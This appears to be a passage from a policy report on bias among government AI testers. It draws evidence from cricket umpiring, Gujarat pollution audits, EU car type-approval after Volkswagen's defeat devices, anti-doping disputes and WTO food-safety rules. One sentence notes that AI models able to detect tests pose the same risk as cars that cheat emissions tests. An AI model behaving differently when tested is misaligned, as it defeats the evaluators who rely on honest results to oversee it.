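Evidence on whether regulators are biased against foreign companies is mixed, and usually weaker, because two regulators seldom judge the same conduct under the same rules. The clearest null result comes from competition policy. *Is E.U. Merger Control Used for Protectionism?* (2018), by Anu Bradford, Robert Jackson and Jonathon Zytnick, examined more than 5,000 mergers reported to the European Commission between 1990 and 2014. It found no evidence that the Commission systematically intervened more when a foreign company was buying a European one. American politicians had often accused the Commission of this, and a few famous cases had seemed to support them.

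Corporate fines appear to show a bias against foreign companies. Brandon Garrett, in *Globalized Corporate Prosecutions* (2011), found that foreign companies convicted in American federal courts tended to pay much larger fines than domestic ones. But many of the foreign cases involved international cartels or bribery, which bring large fines for any company. American prosecutors may also pursue foreign companies only when the offense is serious. A fair comparison would need domestic and foreign companies that had committed the same offense.

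The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can refuse entry to foreign goods that appear to break its rules. In *Hidden Protectionism?* (2019), Robert Grundke and Christoph Moser found signs that the FDA used this power to restrict trade during and after the 2008 recession. The effect came from refusals issued without testing a sample of the product. This is consistent with officials being harsher on foreigners when no test result constrains them. But domestic goods are not inspected at the border, so the study cannot show that the FDA would have treated an equally suspect American product better.

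### How far the figures carry over

Each field resembles AI testing in some ways and differs in others that could change the size of the bias:

| Field | Similar to AI testing | Different from AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| Credit ratings | Experts turn mixed evidence into a judgment of risk, and American and Chinese assessors judge each other's countries | Private companies issue the ratings, and nobody can rerun a country's finances as a test |
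| Winter sports | National bodies choose many of the judges, and only part of the score is objective | Judges decide within minutes, and security is not at stake |
| Bank supervision | Officials examine companies that matter to their own economy, and keep most results confidential | Examiners can compel banks to cooperate, and no bank belongs to a rival state |
| Mergers, fines and imports | Government decisions can help domestic companies against foreign ones | Officials decide whether to punish or block, not just what to report |

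Because of these differences, nobody can convert a rating point or a skating score into a likely error on an AI benchmark. But the skating results give an idea of how much data it would take to detect a similar bias. Zitzewitz noted that 20 to 25 performances are enough to detect a bias of 0.45 standard deviations. The random error in an average of *n* comparisons is about 1/√*n* standard deviations, and a bias must be roughly twice that to be detectable, so the threshold with 20 comparisons is 2/√20, or about 0.45.

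If bias in AI testing were as large as the bias in skating, relative to ordinary disagreement between testers, critics would need about 20 Chinese models that CAISI and a neutral tester had both scored on the same test to detect it. They would also need American models scored by both, to check whether CAISI was stricter with everyone. CAISI has published reports on only about five Chinese models since September 2025. Even if a neutral tester had repeated the tests on all five, critics could detect only a bias of at least about 0.9 standard deviations, twice the size of the one in skating. Detecting a bias half as large as the one in skating would take about 80 models.

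Two testers could each grade the same few hundred replies that Chinese and American models gave to harmful requests, then compare their verdicts. Because there are many more replies than models, this could reveal even a small bias in grading. It could not reveal bias in which models a government chooses to test or which results it publishes.

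## Independent, neutral and randomly assigned testers

Reformers in several fields have tried to reduce bias by changing who assesses. Governments have moved nuclear safety regulators out of bodies that promoted nuclear power. Cricket's governing body brought in umpires from third countries. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists took the choice of pollution auditor away from the factories. These changes address different causes of bias, and the evidence for them ranges from the histories of two countries to a randomized trial.

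### Separating safety from promotion

When an agency both promotes and polices an industry, the usual remedy is to move the safety work to a separate body that is not judged by how fast the industry grows.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 told the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to both promote and regulate nuclear power, according to *History*, an account by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the safety work. During the 1960s, critics complained that the AEC's rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant siting were too lax. By 1974, the NRC recounts, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that separate agencies should do the two jobs. President Ford signed the law that split the AEC that October, and the NRC opened the following January, as Wellock and Boyle (2025) describe in *Atomic Fission*. Research and promotion went to another new agency, which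 became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

Many of the AEC's regulators moved to the NRC and kept their habits. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny found evidence that the old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC's work. The regulators also remained subject to political pressure after the split. According to Wellock and Boyle, the NRC survived an effort to dismantle it in the early 1980s, and in June 2025 President Trump fired one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson.

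Japan kept the promotion and regulation of nuclear power together for longer. Its Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power, much as CAISI belongs to a department that promotes American AI. In March 2011 a tsunami knocked out the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. An inquiry appointed by the Japanese parliament reported in July 2012 that the disaster was man-made, and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO. It found that the regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity. It also warned that replacing staff and renaming institutions would not solve the problem.

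The Rebuild Japan Initiative Foundation, a think tank, ran its own inquiry into the Fukushima nuclear accident, which reported in February 2012. In 2019 it launched a second inquiry to study the lessons, according to the final report of the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2022). The first inquiry described a "myth of absolute safety". Officials and power companies had told the public that the plants were safe, so they hesitated to add precautions that would suggest otherwise. A regulator that has vouched for a product can hesitate for the same reason, even without pressure from industry.

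In September 2012 Japan replaced the old agency with a Nuclear Regulation Authority attached to the environment ministry. The new body has been willing to decide against power companies. In November 2024, for example, it refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. But its separation from METI has also weakened, because in 2023 parliament moved the limit on reactors' operating lives into a law that METI administers.

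In these cases, critics, official inquiries and even supporters of the industry saw the double role as a problem, but the cases don't show how much separating the roles helped. Both countries changed many other things at about the same time, and a regulator is likely to be stricter after a disaster whichever part of government it belongs to. Severe accidents are also too rare to be used to measure the effect. If one happens on average every 5,000 years of reactor operation, fifty reactors have a 90 per cent chance of going ten years without one. Halving the risk would raise that chance only to 95 per cent, so ten years without a severe accident would be almost no evidence of whether the reform worked.

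### Independent budget forecasts

Budget forecasts make a better test, because the true figure becomes known within a year or two and many countries have produced forecasts under different arrangements. A finance ministry has a motive to forecast optimistically, since this lets the government delay spending cuts and tax rises. Jonung and Larch (2006) found biased official growth forecasts in some euro-area countries, suspected political motives, and argued that an independent authority would forecast better than the ministry.

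Eurozone rules cap a government's deficit at 3 per cent of GDP. Frankel and Schreger's *Over-optimistic Official Forecasts and Fiscal Rules in the Eurozone* (2013) found that governments over the cap systematically forecast a rapid improvement that did not come. The bias was smaller in countries where an independent fiscal institution provided forecasts. The working paper reported this reduction for forecasts made while a country was breaking the cap, when its government had most to gain from optimism.

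Honest error is unlikely to explain the governments' forecasts. *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts* (Frankel and Schreger, 2016) compares them with private ones. From 1999 to 2007, euro-area governments wrongly avoided predicting deficits above 3 per cent, but private forecasters did not. If the economy had merely been hard to predict, both groups should have made the same mistake.

It is less certain that the independent institutions caused the improvement, because countries chose whether to set them up. A country whose politicians already wanted honest budgets would be more likely to create such an institution, and also more likely to forecast honestly without one. The timing of the effect counts somewhat against this explanation, since a generally cautious country should have been more cautious in every year. But a political culture that resists the temptation to bias forecasts would produce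 the same pattern even without an independent institution.

### Neutral umpires in cricket

Cricket offers evidence on assessors from neither side. In Test matches, which are played between national teams, two umpires on the field decide whether a batter is out. A batter is out "leg before wicket" (LBW) if the ball hits their leg when it would otherwise have hit the stumps, the wooden posts behind them. The umpire has a few seconds to judge where the ball would have gone, which leaves a lot of room for discretion.

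Until 1994, both umpires in a Test cricket match came from the host country. The International Cricket Council then required one neutral umpire, from a country that was not playing, and from 2002 it required two. *Home bias in officiating* (Sacheti, Gregory-Smith and Paton, 2015) uses these changes to study 1,000 Tests played between 1986 and 2012. The last column of the table shows how many fewer leg-before-wicket (LBW) dismissals home batters had than visiting batters per innings (one team's turn to bat), adjusted for the strength of the teams, the host country and the length of the innings.

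| Umpires | Matches | LBWs per innings, home batters | LBWs per innings, visitors | Adjusted home advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two home | 206 | 1.32 | 1.57 | 0.284 |
| One home, one neutral | 348 | 1.28 | 1.42 | 0.134 |
| Two neutral | 446 | 1.46 | 1.47 | 0.083 (not significant) |

Home players know the local conditions, so some of their advantage may be skill. Sacheti and colleagues assumed that this part stayed the same whoever was umpiring, which allows a simple subtraction:

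umpires' home bias = advantage with home umpires − advantage with neutral umpires = 0.284 − 0.083 = 0.201.

Summaries of these results have exaggerated or muddled them. The paper equates the first figure, 0.284, with roughly one extra decision for the home team in every innings, but it is about one in every three and a half innings. The Conversation's *It's just not cricket* reported that visitors were out LBW about 16 per cent more often with two home umpires. By the raw averages, home batters were out 16 per cent less often than visitors, which means visitors were out 19 per cent more often than home batters.

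The statistical evidence is also weaker than the neat decline in the table suggests. Sacheti and colleagues called the difference between matches with two home umpires and matches with two neutral umpires significant. Their published margins of error imply that luck would produce a gap at least that large about 9 per cent of the time, or half that if counting only gaps in the expected direction.

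A bigger difficulty is that the three groups of matches come from different periods. Off-field match referees arrived in 1992 and ball-tracking on television in 2001, and either could have made umpires more careful. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind* (Fernando and George, 2022) addresses this by comparing Tests with one-day internationals. The 1994 rule did not apply to one-day internationals, which kept two home umpires. Anything that affected all of international cricket should have changed both kinds of match, so a change in Tests alone suggests that the neutral umpire was the cause.

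One study found that umpiring pairs with one neutral member gave 14 per cent more discretionary decisions against the home team and 23 per cent fewer against the visitors. The number of decisions that left umpires little discretion did not change, which suggests that the difference came from the umpires' behavior rather than the players'.

Part of the improvement came from the home umpires themselves. When two of them worked together, they gave 14 per cent more decisions against visitors than against their own side. When paired with a neutral colleague, home umpires showed no detectable bias, even though the two made their decisions separately and almost never discussed them. The effect was strongest when the neutral umpire was a senior official and the pair had not worked together before. In later matches without a neutral colleague, some only days afterward, home umpires were as biased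 as before. Fernando and George concluded that home umpires had acted this way to look fair in front of an outsider, not because they had changed their minds.

Two other reforms did less to reduce bias. From 1992, match referees scored each umpire's performance, and the scores affected promotions and contracts, but this had little detectable effect. Adding a second neutral umpire in 2002 did not reduce the bias further. The table shows a smaller home advantage with two neutral umpires (0.083) than with one (0.134), but the difference is well within the margin of error. Fernando and George found a similar pattern at Indian polling stations, where having one election official from a minority affected minority parties' votes and adding a second had no further effect.

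Neutral assessors do not always reduce bias. Fernando and George cite a study of dressage in which judges favored riders from their fellow judges' countries, perhaps because the sport's rules encourage judges to agree. A neutral assessor on a panel that seeks consensus might therefore adopt the other members' bias. Sacheti and colleagues cite a study of Champions League football in which home teams kept their advantage under neutral referees, possibly because the crowd influenced the referees.

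The two cricket studies differ on how much crowds influence umpires. Sacheti and colleagues found most of the home umpires' bias in the last two innings, when crowds are smaller but a decision is more likely to settle the match. They concluded that loyalty was the main cause. Fernando and George found more decisions against visitors at weekends, when crowds are larger. Either way, working with a neutral colleague seems to have reduced the bias, but if crowds matter, even neutral assessors need some protection from an angry public.

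### When the home umpires came back

In June 2020 the International Cricket Council relaxed the neutrality rule to reduce travel during the pandemic. If home umpires were biased by nature, the old advantage should have returned. *Can Awareness Reduce (and Reverse) Identity-Driven Bias in Judgement* (Chowdhury, Jewell and Singleton, 2024) compares 63 Tests from the pandemic, nearly all with two home umpires, with 90 from the previous two and a half years, all with two neutral umpires.

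The home advantage in LBW decisions shrank instead. Under neutral umpires, home batters had suffered 26 per cent fewer LBWs than visitors, after adjustment for the venue, the teams' strength and other factors. Under home umpires, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that the home umpires knew about earlier home umpires' reputation for bias and overcompensated. But the change was significant only at the 10 per cent level, and it was not significant after adjustment for how many decisions the teams had challenged.

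The safer conclusion is that the old bias did not come back. In 2020, unlike in 1990, television showed the path of every ball, teams could challenge decisions, and the Council could drop a poorly performing umpire from its elite panel. Close scrutiny may therefore partly substitute for neutrality where outsiders can check each decision.

The pandemic study also raises a problem for the earlier subtraction. Between 2017 and 2020, with two neutral umpires, visitors had 0.32 more LBWs per innings than home batters, a larger raw gap than the 0.25 that Sacheti and colleagues found under two home umpires. Either neutral umpires had started to favor home teams, or the home players' real advantage had grown. If that advantage can change so much, changes in it, rather than in umpiring, may explain some of the decline in the table. This objection applies less to Fernando and George's comparison with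 one-day matches, because a general change in home players' advantage should have affected both kinds of match.

### Assigned auditors in Gujarat

The third design keeps the testers but changes who chooses and pays them. Since 1996 Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year and reports the readings to the state's pollution regulator. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could lose them for false reports, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, but the plants chose and paid their auditors. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

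Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the regulator's help. They divided 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat at random into two groups of nearly equal size. One group kept the old system. For the other, the researchers changed four things over two years:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
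- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- They had engineering colleges repeat 20 per cent of the readings in unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year they tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

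Repeat visits to plants under the old system showed that its reports were unreliable. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the repeat readings found that 59 per cent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the legal limit.

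The new system cut these false reports by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so better auditors do not explain the improvement. Some cheating continued. Under the new system, 39 per cent of auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the repeat readings.

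About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treated group than in the untreated group, mostly because of cleaner waste water. This result is less certain than the one on false reports, because a few very dirty plants in the untreated group account for part of it. The estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the most extreme readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

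The regulator rarely punished small violations, which probably explains why pollution fell without more plants obeying the law. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Accurate testing changes behavior only as far as someone acts on the results. Here, only the dirtiest plants had much to fear from an honest report, and they made the biggest cuts.

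Duflo and colleagues cannot say which of the four changes mattered most, because every treated plant got all four and there were too few plants to test each one separately. The changes also depend on one another. An auditor who is paid more but never checked can keep the extra money instead of spending it on measurement. Repeat readings are a weak deterrent if plants can still reward a lenient auditor with next year's contract, and random assignment achieves little if the fee does not cover the cost of measuring.

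Paying auditors for accuracy, which started a year after the other changes, may have had an effect of its own. When it started, the pollution that auditors reported from treated plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations compared with the other group. But the timing was not random, so something else that changed at the start of the second year could have caused the rise.

The trial lasted only two years. Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing the repeat visits might eventually collude with the auditors. They estimate the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit from lower pollution at $7,300, but call these numbers far from definitive.

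### Strength of evidence and kinds of bias

The Gujarat trial provides the strongest evidence, because the researchers randomly assigned plants to the new system and could check the auditors' reports against a second measurement. The evidence for neutral umpires is the next strongest. The comparison with one-day matches gives good reason to think the 1994 rule worked, but the pandemic results leave it unclear how much neutrality adds once cameras follow every ball. Separating safety from promotion has the weakest support, which consists of two national histories with no comparison group and a correlation among countries that chose their own fiscal institutions.

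When a central body assigns and pays testers, they depend less on the companies they test and soften their findings less. This worked in Gujarat because the people who assigned and paid the auditors wanted accurate readings. If a government with a stake in the results assigned and paid the testers, the same system could make them more dependent on that government.

Moving testers out of a ministry that wants the industry to grow addresses one incentive to understate domestic risks. It does little to stop them from overstating a rival's risks, since they still work for a government with a rival. Using neutral testers addresses national loyalty itself. It is also the only one of these designs with evidence of an effect on both biases, because neutral umpires led to more decisions against the home team and fewer against the visitors. However, a tester from a third country may not be neutral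 if it depends on one of the rivals for trade, defense or access to models.

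## A second tester with power to check the first

A government can also keep a tester that may be biased and let another authority re-test what the first has passed. European car pollution rules and anti-doping rules in sport offer examples. In most of them, the second authority had interests of its own, though in at least one of those cases it was still right.

### One approval for the whole European market

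Before a new car model goes on sale in the European Union, a national authority must certify that it meets EU safety and pollution limits. One country's certificate, known as a type approval, is valid in every other member state. After the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, the European Parliament held an inquiry into how this system had worked for diesel cars. *Report on the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (Gieseke and Gerbrandy, 2017) sets out the findings.

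A carmaker could apply to any of the 28 national authorities. It usually chose and paid the company that ran the tests, often in the carmaker's own laboratory. Authorities interpreted the rules differently and earned fees from applicants, so a carmaker could look for the most lenient or the cheapest authority, although many chose for geographic or historical reasons. Authorities rarely refused an application, because carmakers that expected a refusal withdrew first. Luxembourg's authority had no test facilities and could review 3.5 test reports an hour, according to the campaign group Transport & Environment (2016).

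Only the authority that had approved a car could effectively withdraw the approval. Officials in another country who found that the car broke the limits could complain, but they depended on the first authority to act.

### How American tests exposed Volkswagen

The EU's laboratory test for emissions took about 20 minutes and followed a fixed pattern. By 2011, scientists at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had found that diesel cars gave off far more nitrogen oxides on the road than in the laboratory. In 2013 they discussed the possible use of defeat devices, which weaken a car's pollution controls outside the test. Yet Gieseke and Gerbrandy found that no authority in the EU searched for such a device before September 2015.

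Germany's authority, the KBA, said it had seen no clear signs of illegal devices and therefore no need for further tests. *National technical services and type approval authorities*, an account by the Greens/EFA party group in the European Parliament, calls this reasoning circular because the KBA could not have found clearer signs without further tests.

The discovery came from the United States, where in 2014 researchers at West Virginia University, working with the nonprofit International Council on Clean Transportation, measured high emissions from Volkswagen diesels in use, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and California's air regulator then investigated and demanded an explanation. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that the cars contained defeat devices. The software detected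 the official test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during it, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The American case covered about 482,000 cars, but Volkswagen had installed the software in 11 million worldwide.

The EPA had been certifying these cars since the 2009 model year, so the American system also failed at first. But it gave officials more freedom to be strict. Carmakers' fees go to the US Treasury and Congress sets the EPA's budget, so the agency doesn't lose fees by being strict. American authorities also repeat about 15 per cent of carmakers' tests, some chosen at random, according to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019).

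The accusation against Volkswagen was true, even though the US government had a motive to find fault with a competitor of General Motors and Ford. Anyone who judged it only by the accuser's interests would have wrongly dismissed it. There is also evidence against a campaign to hurt German companies. The university researchers had tested a BMW too, and it mostly stayed within the emissions limit. American regulators had also caught General Motors using a defeat device in 1995.

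A correct finding can still lead to an unfair penalty. Volkswagen paid a $2.8 billion criminal fine and a $1.45 billion civil penalty in the United States. The European Court of Auditors found that by early 2019 no EU country had penalized a carmaker for breaking type-approval rules. Volkswagen and its subsidiary Audi had, however, agreed to pay €1.8 billion to two German states under other laws. The Americans may have been harsh on a foreign company, or the Europeans soft on their own. Volkswagen had also pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice in the United States, which would raise any company's fine.

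### Germany accuses Fiat Chrysler, and Italy defends it

After the Volkswagen emissions scandal, several EU countries re-tested diesel cars, mainly ones they had approved themselves. Almost all the cars exceeded the emissions limits on the road, some by more than ten times. But apart from the Volkswagens already exposed, no authority concluded that a car it had approved contained an illegal device. By the time of the inquiry's report, an authority had identified only one other possible illegal device, in a car that a different country had approved.

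Germany's KBA claimed that a Fiat Chrysler model approved in Italy switched off its exhaust treatment after 22 minutes, just after the standard test would have ended, according to EUbusiness' *Car emissions*. Fiat Chrysler's chief technical officer told the inquiry that the model met emission standards. EU law allowed carmakers to reduce pollution controls where necessary to protect the engine, and most said they relied on that exemption. The Italian transport ministry did not accept the German interpretation of the law. Germany could not withdraw an Italian approval, so the dispute went to mediation with the Commission.

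Italy's own investigation was lenient with Fiat Chrysler. According to Transport & Environment's *EU oversight of vehicle testing gaining support as Fiat fiasco revealed*, an independent laboratory tested other brands, but Fiat Chrysler's cars were tested at the company's site in Turin. Three of its seven models were left out of the road tests without explanation, even though their engines had done badly in German and French tests. Transport & Environment campaigns for stricter rules, but if these details are right, Italy clearly failed the swap test.

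Germany had its own reason to draw attention to another country's carmaker, and the Commission thought both governments had been too lenient at home. It opened legal proceedings against Germany, among others, for not penalizing Volkswagen, and against Italy for not dealing with the concerns about Fiat Chrysler. Meanwhile, Italy's competition authority fined Volkswagen €5 million.

The German accusation may still have been true. In 2017 the EPA accused Fiat Chrysler of hiding emissions software in other diesel models, and the company's American subsidiary pleaded guilty in 2022. That case does not settle who was right about the car in the German complaint. It does show that an accusation from a second country deserved a proper hearing even if that country had an interest in the result, and the European rules did not guarantee one.

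### What the EU changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), which took effect in September 2020, created a second tester with legal powers:

- The Commission must test cars already on the market, at its own expense.
- It can order recalls across the EU and fine a carmaker up to €30,000 per car.
- It reviews the work of national authorities.
- Each country must test at least one car for every 40,000 registered, with a minimum of five a year, and at least a fifth of these tests must cover exhaust emissions.
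- A country can act against an illegal car on its own territory without waiting for the authority that approved it.

The European Court of Auditors calculated that the national minimum for emissions tests might be only three cars a year in the Netherlands. If one model in 20 breaks the limits, three tests of randomly chosen models would have a 14 per cent chance of finding at least one that does, while 50 tests would have a 92 per cent chance. The Joint Research Centre planned to test 40 to 50 models a year for the Commission, so its tests probably account for most of the chance of catching a cheat.

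The Commission can fine a carmaker only if no member state has already done so, so a government that wanted to protect a national champion could try to impose a small fine first. The regulation requires fines to be large enough to deter, but it gives little guidance on how large that is.

The original proposal would also have banned carmakers from paying testing companies directly, similar to part of the Gujarat reform. Legislators dropped that ban, according to Legalblog.ie's *Surveillance Vehicles [EU]*.

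Six years after the regulation took effect, there is good evidence that the Commission uses its power to test, but little evidence that its testing has made national authorities stricter. European Energy Innovation's *New rules on cleaner and safer cars now apply across Europe* reports that before 2020 the Joint Research Centre's tests mostly helped officials write rules. The centre has since published compliance results, including those from 2022 in its *European market surveillance of motor vehicles*. The Commission does not appear to have fined any carmaker under the regulation. This may be because carmakers obey the law for fear of a fine, or because the Commission is reluctant to impose one.

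Cleaner cars are not clear evidence that the Commission's new powers worked either. By November 2018, 463 diesel types from 28 brands met a standard that capped nitrogen oxides at 168 milligrams per kilometer in a new road test. Earlier diesels built to the Euro 6 standard had averaged about 450 milligrams on the road. This improvement came almost two years before the Commission got its new powers, so a better test achieved it without a second tester. The regulation also applied to every EU country at once, so there is no similar group of countries to compare them with.

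### The Chinese swimmers

In sport, a second authority has long had the power to challenge the first. National anti-doping agencies test athletes and handle most cases under common rules. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which governments and the Olympic movement fund, reviews their decisions and can appeal them to the Court of Arbitration for Sport.

In the first three days of January 2021, 23 Chinese swimmers produced 28 positive tests for trimetazidine, a banned heart drug. China's anti-doping agency, CHINADA, decided they had swallowed it by accident and cleared them without suspensions. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) accepted this and did not appeal. Two of the swimmers won gold medals at the Tokyo Olympics that summer, and the public learned of the positive tests only in 2024. American officials accused both agencies of failing to enforce the rules.

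The Chinese explanation was that food at the swimmers' hotel had been contaminated. A shared kitchen could explain why so many swimmers tested positive at once. Investigators found traces of the drug in the kitchen, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported, but nobody established how the drug got there.

WADA said it had no evidence against the contamination explanation. To win an appeal, it would have had to convince the court that contamination was not the more likely cause. Its outside lawyers advised that it would lose, according to Swimming World's *WADA-Appointed Independent Prosecutor Exonerates WADA in Chinese Doping Case*.

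The main American objection was that nobody had properly investigated. Travis Tygart, chief executive of the American anti-doping agency USADA, argued in *Statement from USADA CEO Travis T. Tygart on WADA's Full Cottier Report* that it was still unknown whether the swimmers had taken the drug by accident or on purpose. This objection is compatible with the lawyers' advice. WADA relied on a file that the Chinese authorities had largely put together, and a second tester that sees only the first tester's evidence will usually have to agree with it.

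WADA appointed a Swiss prosecutor, Eric Cottier, to review its conduct. In 2024 he found no sign that it had favored China and called its decision not to appeal reasonable. But in his final report, he also found that CHINADA had broken the rules by not provisionally suspending the swimmers, according to Swimming World's *Final Report on Chinese Doping Cases Casts Blame on CHINADA*. He thought WADA's silence about these breaches was "curious", according to ABC News' *Lawyer says Chinese doping case handled 'reasonably'*.

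The criticisms deserve more weight than the acquittal, because WADA had chosen both the investigator and the questions. The questions concerned WADA's handling of the case, so the review could not determine whether the swimmers had doped. Tygart asked for neutral third parties to choose a new investigator and decide what to investigate. Instead, WADA set up a working group, and in December 2024 its executive committee unanimously approved reforms, according to WADA's *Working Group Cottier Report Implementation* (2024).

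### The dispute in late 2026

The United States has withheld its WADA dues since 2024, partly over the swimmers and partly over WADA's earlier response to Russian doping. It owes $11.4 million, according to Mile A Minute's *WADA's 2027 budget rises to $56.3 million* (2026). The Olympic movement matches government payments, so WADA could lose twice the amount withheld. For 2026 that would be nearly $8 million, or about 15 per cent of its budget. When a funder stops paying because it dislikes a decision, the tester has a reason to please that funder next time, even if the complaint is justified.

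The United States lost its seat on WADA's executive committee because it had not paid. In September 2026 the committee decided that, from January 2027, host countries' agencies may not choose which athletes to test at the Olympics. Their staff also may not test their own country's athletes unless there is no practical alternative. The US government opposed the change, citing the cost and difficulty for the 2028 Games in Los Angeles, according to *WADA tightens Olympic anti-doping rules despite US opposition* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. Frodyma (2026) reported in June, in *WADA Discusses Need for Independent Testing at Major Events*, that USADA had also objected. Officials in both countries therefore have a record of defending arrangements that keep decisions about their athletes in their own country.

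A recent American case comes close to a swap test. The sprinter Erriyon Knighton tested positive for a banned steroid in March 2024 and blamed contaminated oxtail. An American tribunal accepted this explanation. USADA did not appeal, but WADA and World Athletics, the sport's governing body, did. In September 2025 the Court of Arbitration for Sport found too little evidence that imported oxtail could have caused the result, and it banned Knighton for four years. Switzerland's highest court has since rejected Knighton's appeal, according to *US sprinter Knighton loses appeal, four-year ban upheld* (2026).

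WADA thus challenged an American claim of contamination after accepting a Chinese one. The rulings suggest it was right to challenge the American claim, but no court has examined the Chinese one, so the rulings cannot show whether WADA held both countries to the same standard. The cases also differ, since a shared kitchen may be a more plausible source for 23 positive tests than oxtail is for one. But Knighton had to convince arbitrators, while CHINADA cleared the swimmers without bringing charges.

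### When a second tester helps

Four conditions seem to explain much of the difference between these outcomes, though five cases are too few to prove it.

| Second authority | Could it examine the same thing? | Did both sides accept the method? | Could it act? | Was it neutral? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US agencies on Volkswagen | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Volkswagen admitted cheating |
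| Germany on Fiat Chrysler | Yes | No | No | No | Mediation |
| European Commission since 2020 | Yes | Mostly | Yes | More than national authorities | Regular tests, no known fines |
| WADA on the Chinese swimmers | Mainly through China's file | Yes | By appeal | Disputed | No appeal |
| WADA on Knighton | Yes | Yes | By appeal | Disputed | Four-year ban |

The second tester needs access to whatever is in dispute, which may not be what the first tester measured. Everyone accepted that the swimmers' samples contained trimetazidine, but the argument was about a hotel kitchen, which nobody could inspect as it had been in January 2021. Knighton's defense was easier to check because experts could examine what imported oxtail usually contains.

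Both sides also need to agree on what counts as a failure. Germany and Italy disagreed about what the law allowed, so more measurements of the Fiat Chrysler model would not have settled their dispute. But agreeing to repeat the same test is risky. If two testers each miss half of all cheats independently, a quarter of the cheats will escape both. If they share a test that the product can detect, all of the cheats may escape. Every authority in Europe could have repeated the official laboratory test on a Volkswagen, and the car would have passed each time. In January 2017 the Commission therefore recommended varying the test conditions unpredictably. The same risk applies to AI models that can detect tests. A joint test, such as the American and British test of Kimi K3, gives no protection against a mistake in the shared method.

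A second tester without the power to act can only publish its results and hope the first authority changes its mind. Germany had to ask for mediation, while the American agencies could use their own law against Volkswagen. WADA can appeal a decision, which puts the evidence before a court that neither national agency controls, but it cannot overturn the decision itself.

Neutrality matters more when the second tester has to decide whether weak evidence justifies an appeal, as WADA did with the swimmers, than when the evidence is decisive, as it was against Volkswagen. Rival testers with opposite interests may not be a good substitute for a neutral one, even though each has a reason to look for the other's failures. Europe's carmaking countries had that reason for years, and none of them exposed Volkswagen. They may have kept quiet because their own carmakers were vulnerable too. Gieseke and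 Gerbrandy concluded that most diesel cars seemed to use some strategy to defeat the test, so a country that accused its neighbor could expect an accusation in return.

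## Rules on disclosure and equal treatment

Some reforms leave a possibly biased assessor in place and limit its discretion with rules. Trade law requires governments to treat similar risks alike. Other rules make assessors put their names to their scores, publish specific findings or record their disagreements.

### The duty to treat like risks alike

Governments sometimes keep out foreign food by calling it unsafe when they mainly want to protect their own farmers. The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, in force since 1995, is meant to prevent this while still letting governments protect health. Under Article 2.2, a health measure on food, animals or plants must go no further than necessary and must be supported by sufficient scientific evidence. Article 5.1 requires a risk assessment. A government that lacks sufficient evidence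 can act provisionally under Article 5.7, but it must look for better evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time.

Article 5.5 requires governments to avoid "arbitrary or unjustifiable distinctions" in how much protection they demand in different situations, if those distinctions result in discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. A country may still be as cautious as it likes, but if it accepts a risk from one product, it needs a good reason to refuse the same risk from another.

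Article 5.5 is close to the swap test, but it applies to decisions the government has actually made rather than a hypothetical one.

### Australia's salmon ban

In 1975 Australia banned imports of salmon unless they had been treated to prevent the spread of disease. In practice, it let in heat-treated salmon for people to eat but not fresh, chilled or frozen salmon. Canada asked for access, and Australian officials studied the risk from wild salmon caught in the Pacific. Their draft report of May 1995 recommended allowing the fish in under certain conditions, but the final report of December 1996 recommended keeping the ban, and Australia kept it.

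Canada took the case to the WTO, where a panel ruled against Australia in June 1998. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled on the appeal that October, in *Australia* (1998). It found that the panel should have examined the ban rather than the heat-treatment rule, and then worked through the case again.

The judges started with the risk assessment, which had to identify the diseases, evaluate how likely each was to enter and spread, and evaluate how much the possible precautions would reduce that likelihood. Australia's final report listed 24 diseases and many precautions, but often stated only that something bad could happen. The judges ruled that showing a possibility was not enough. Australia had to evaluate the likelihood, though it could express it in words instead of numbers.

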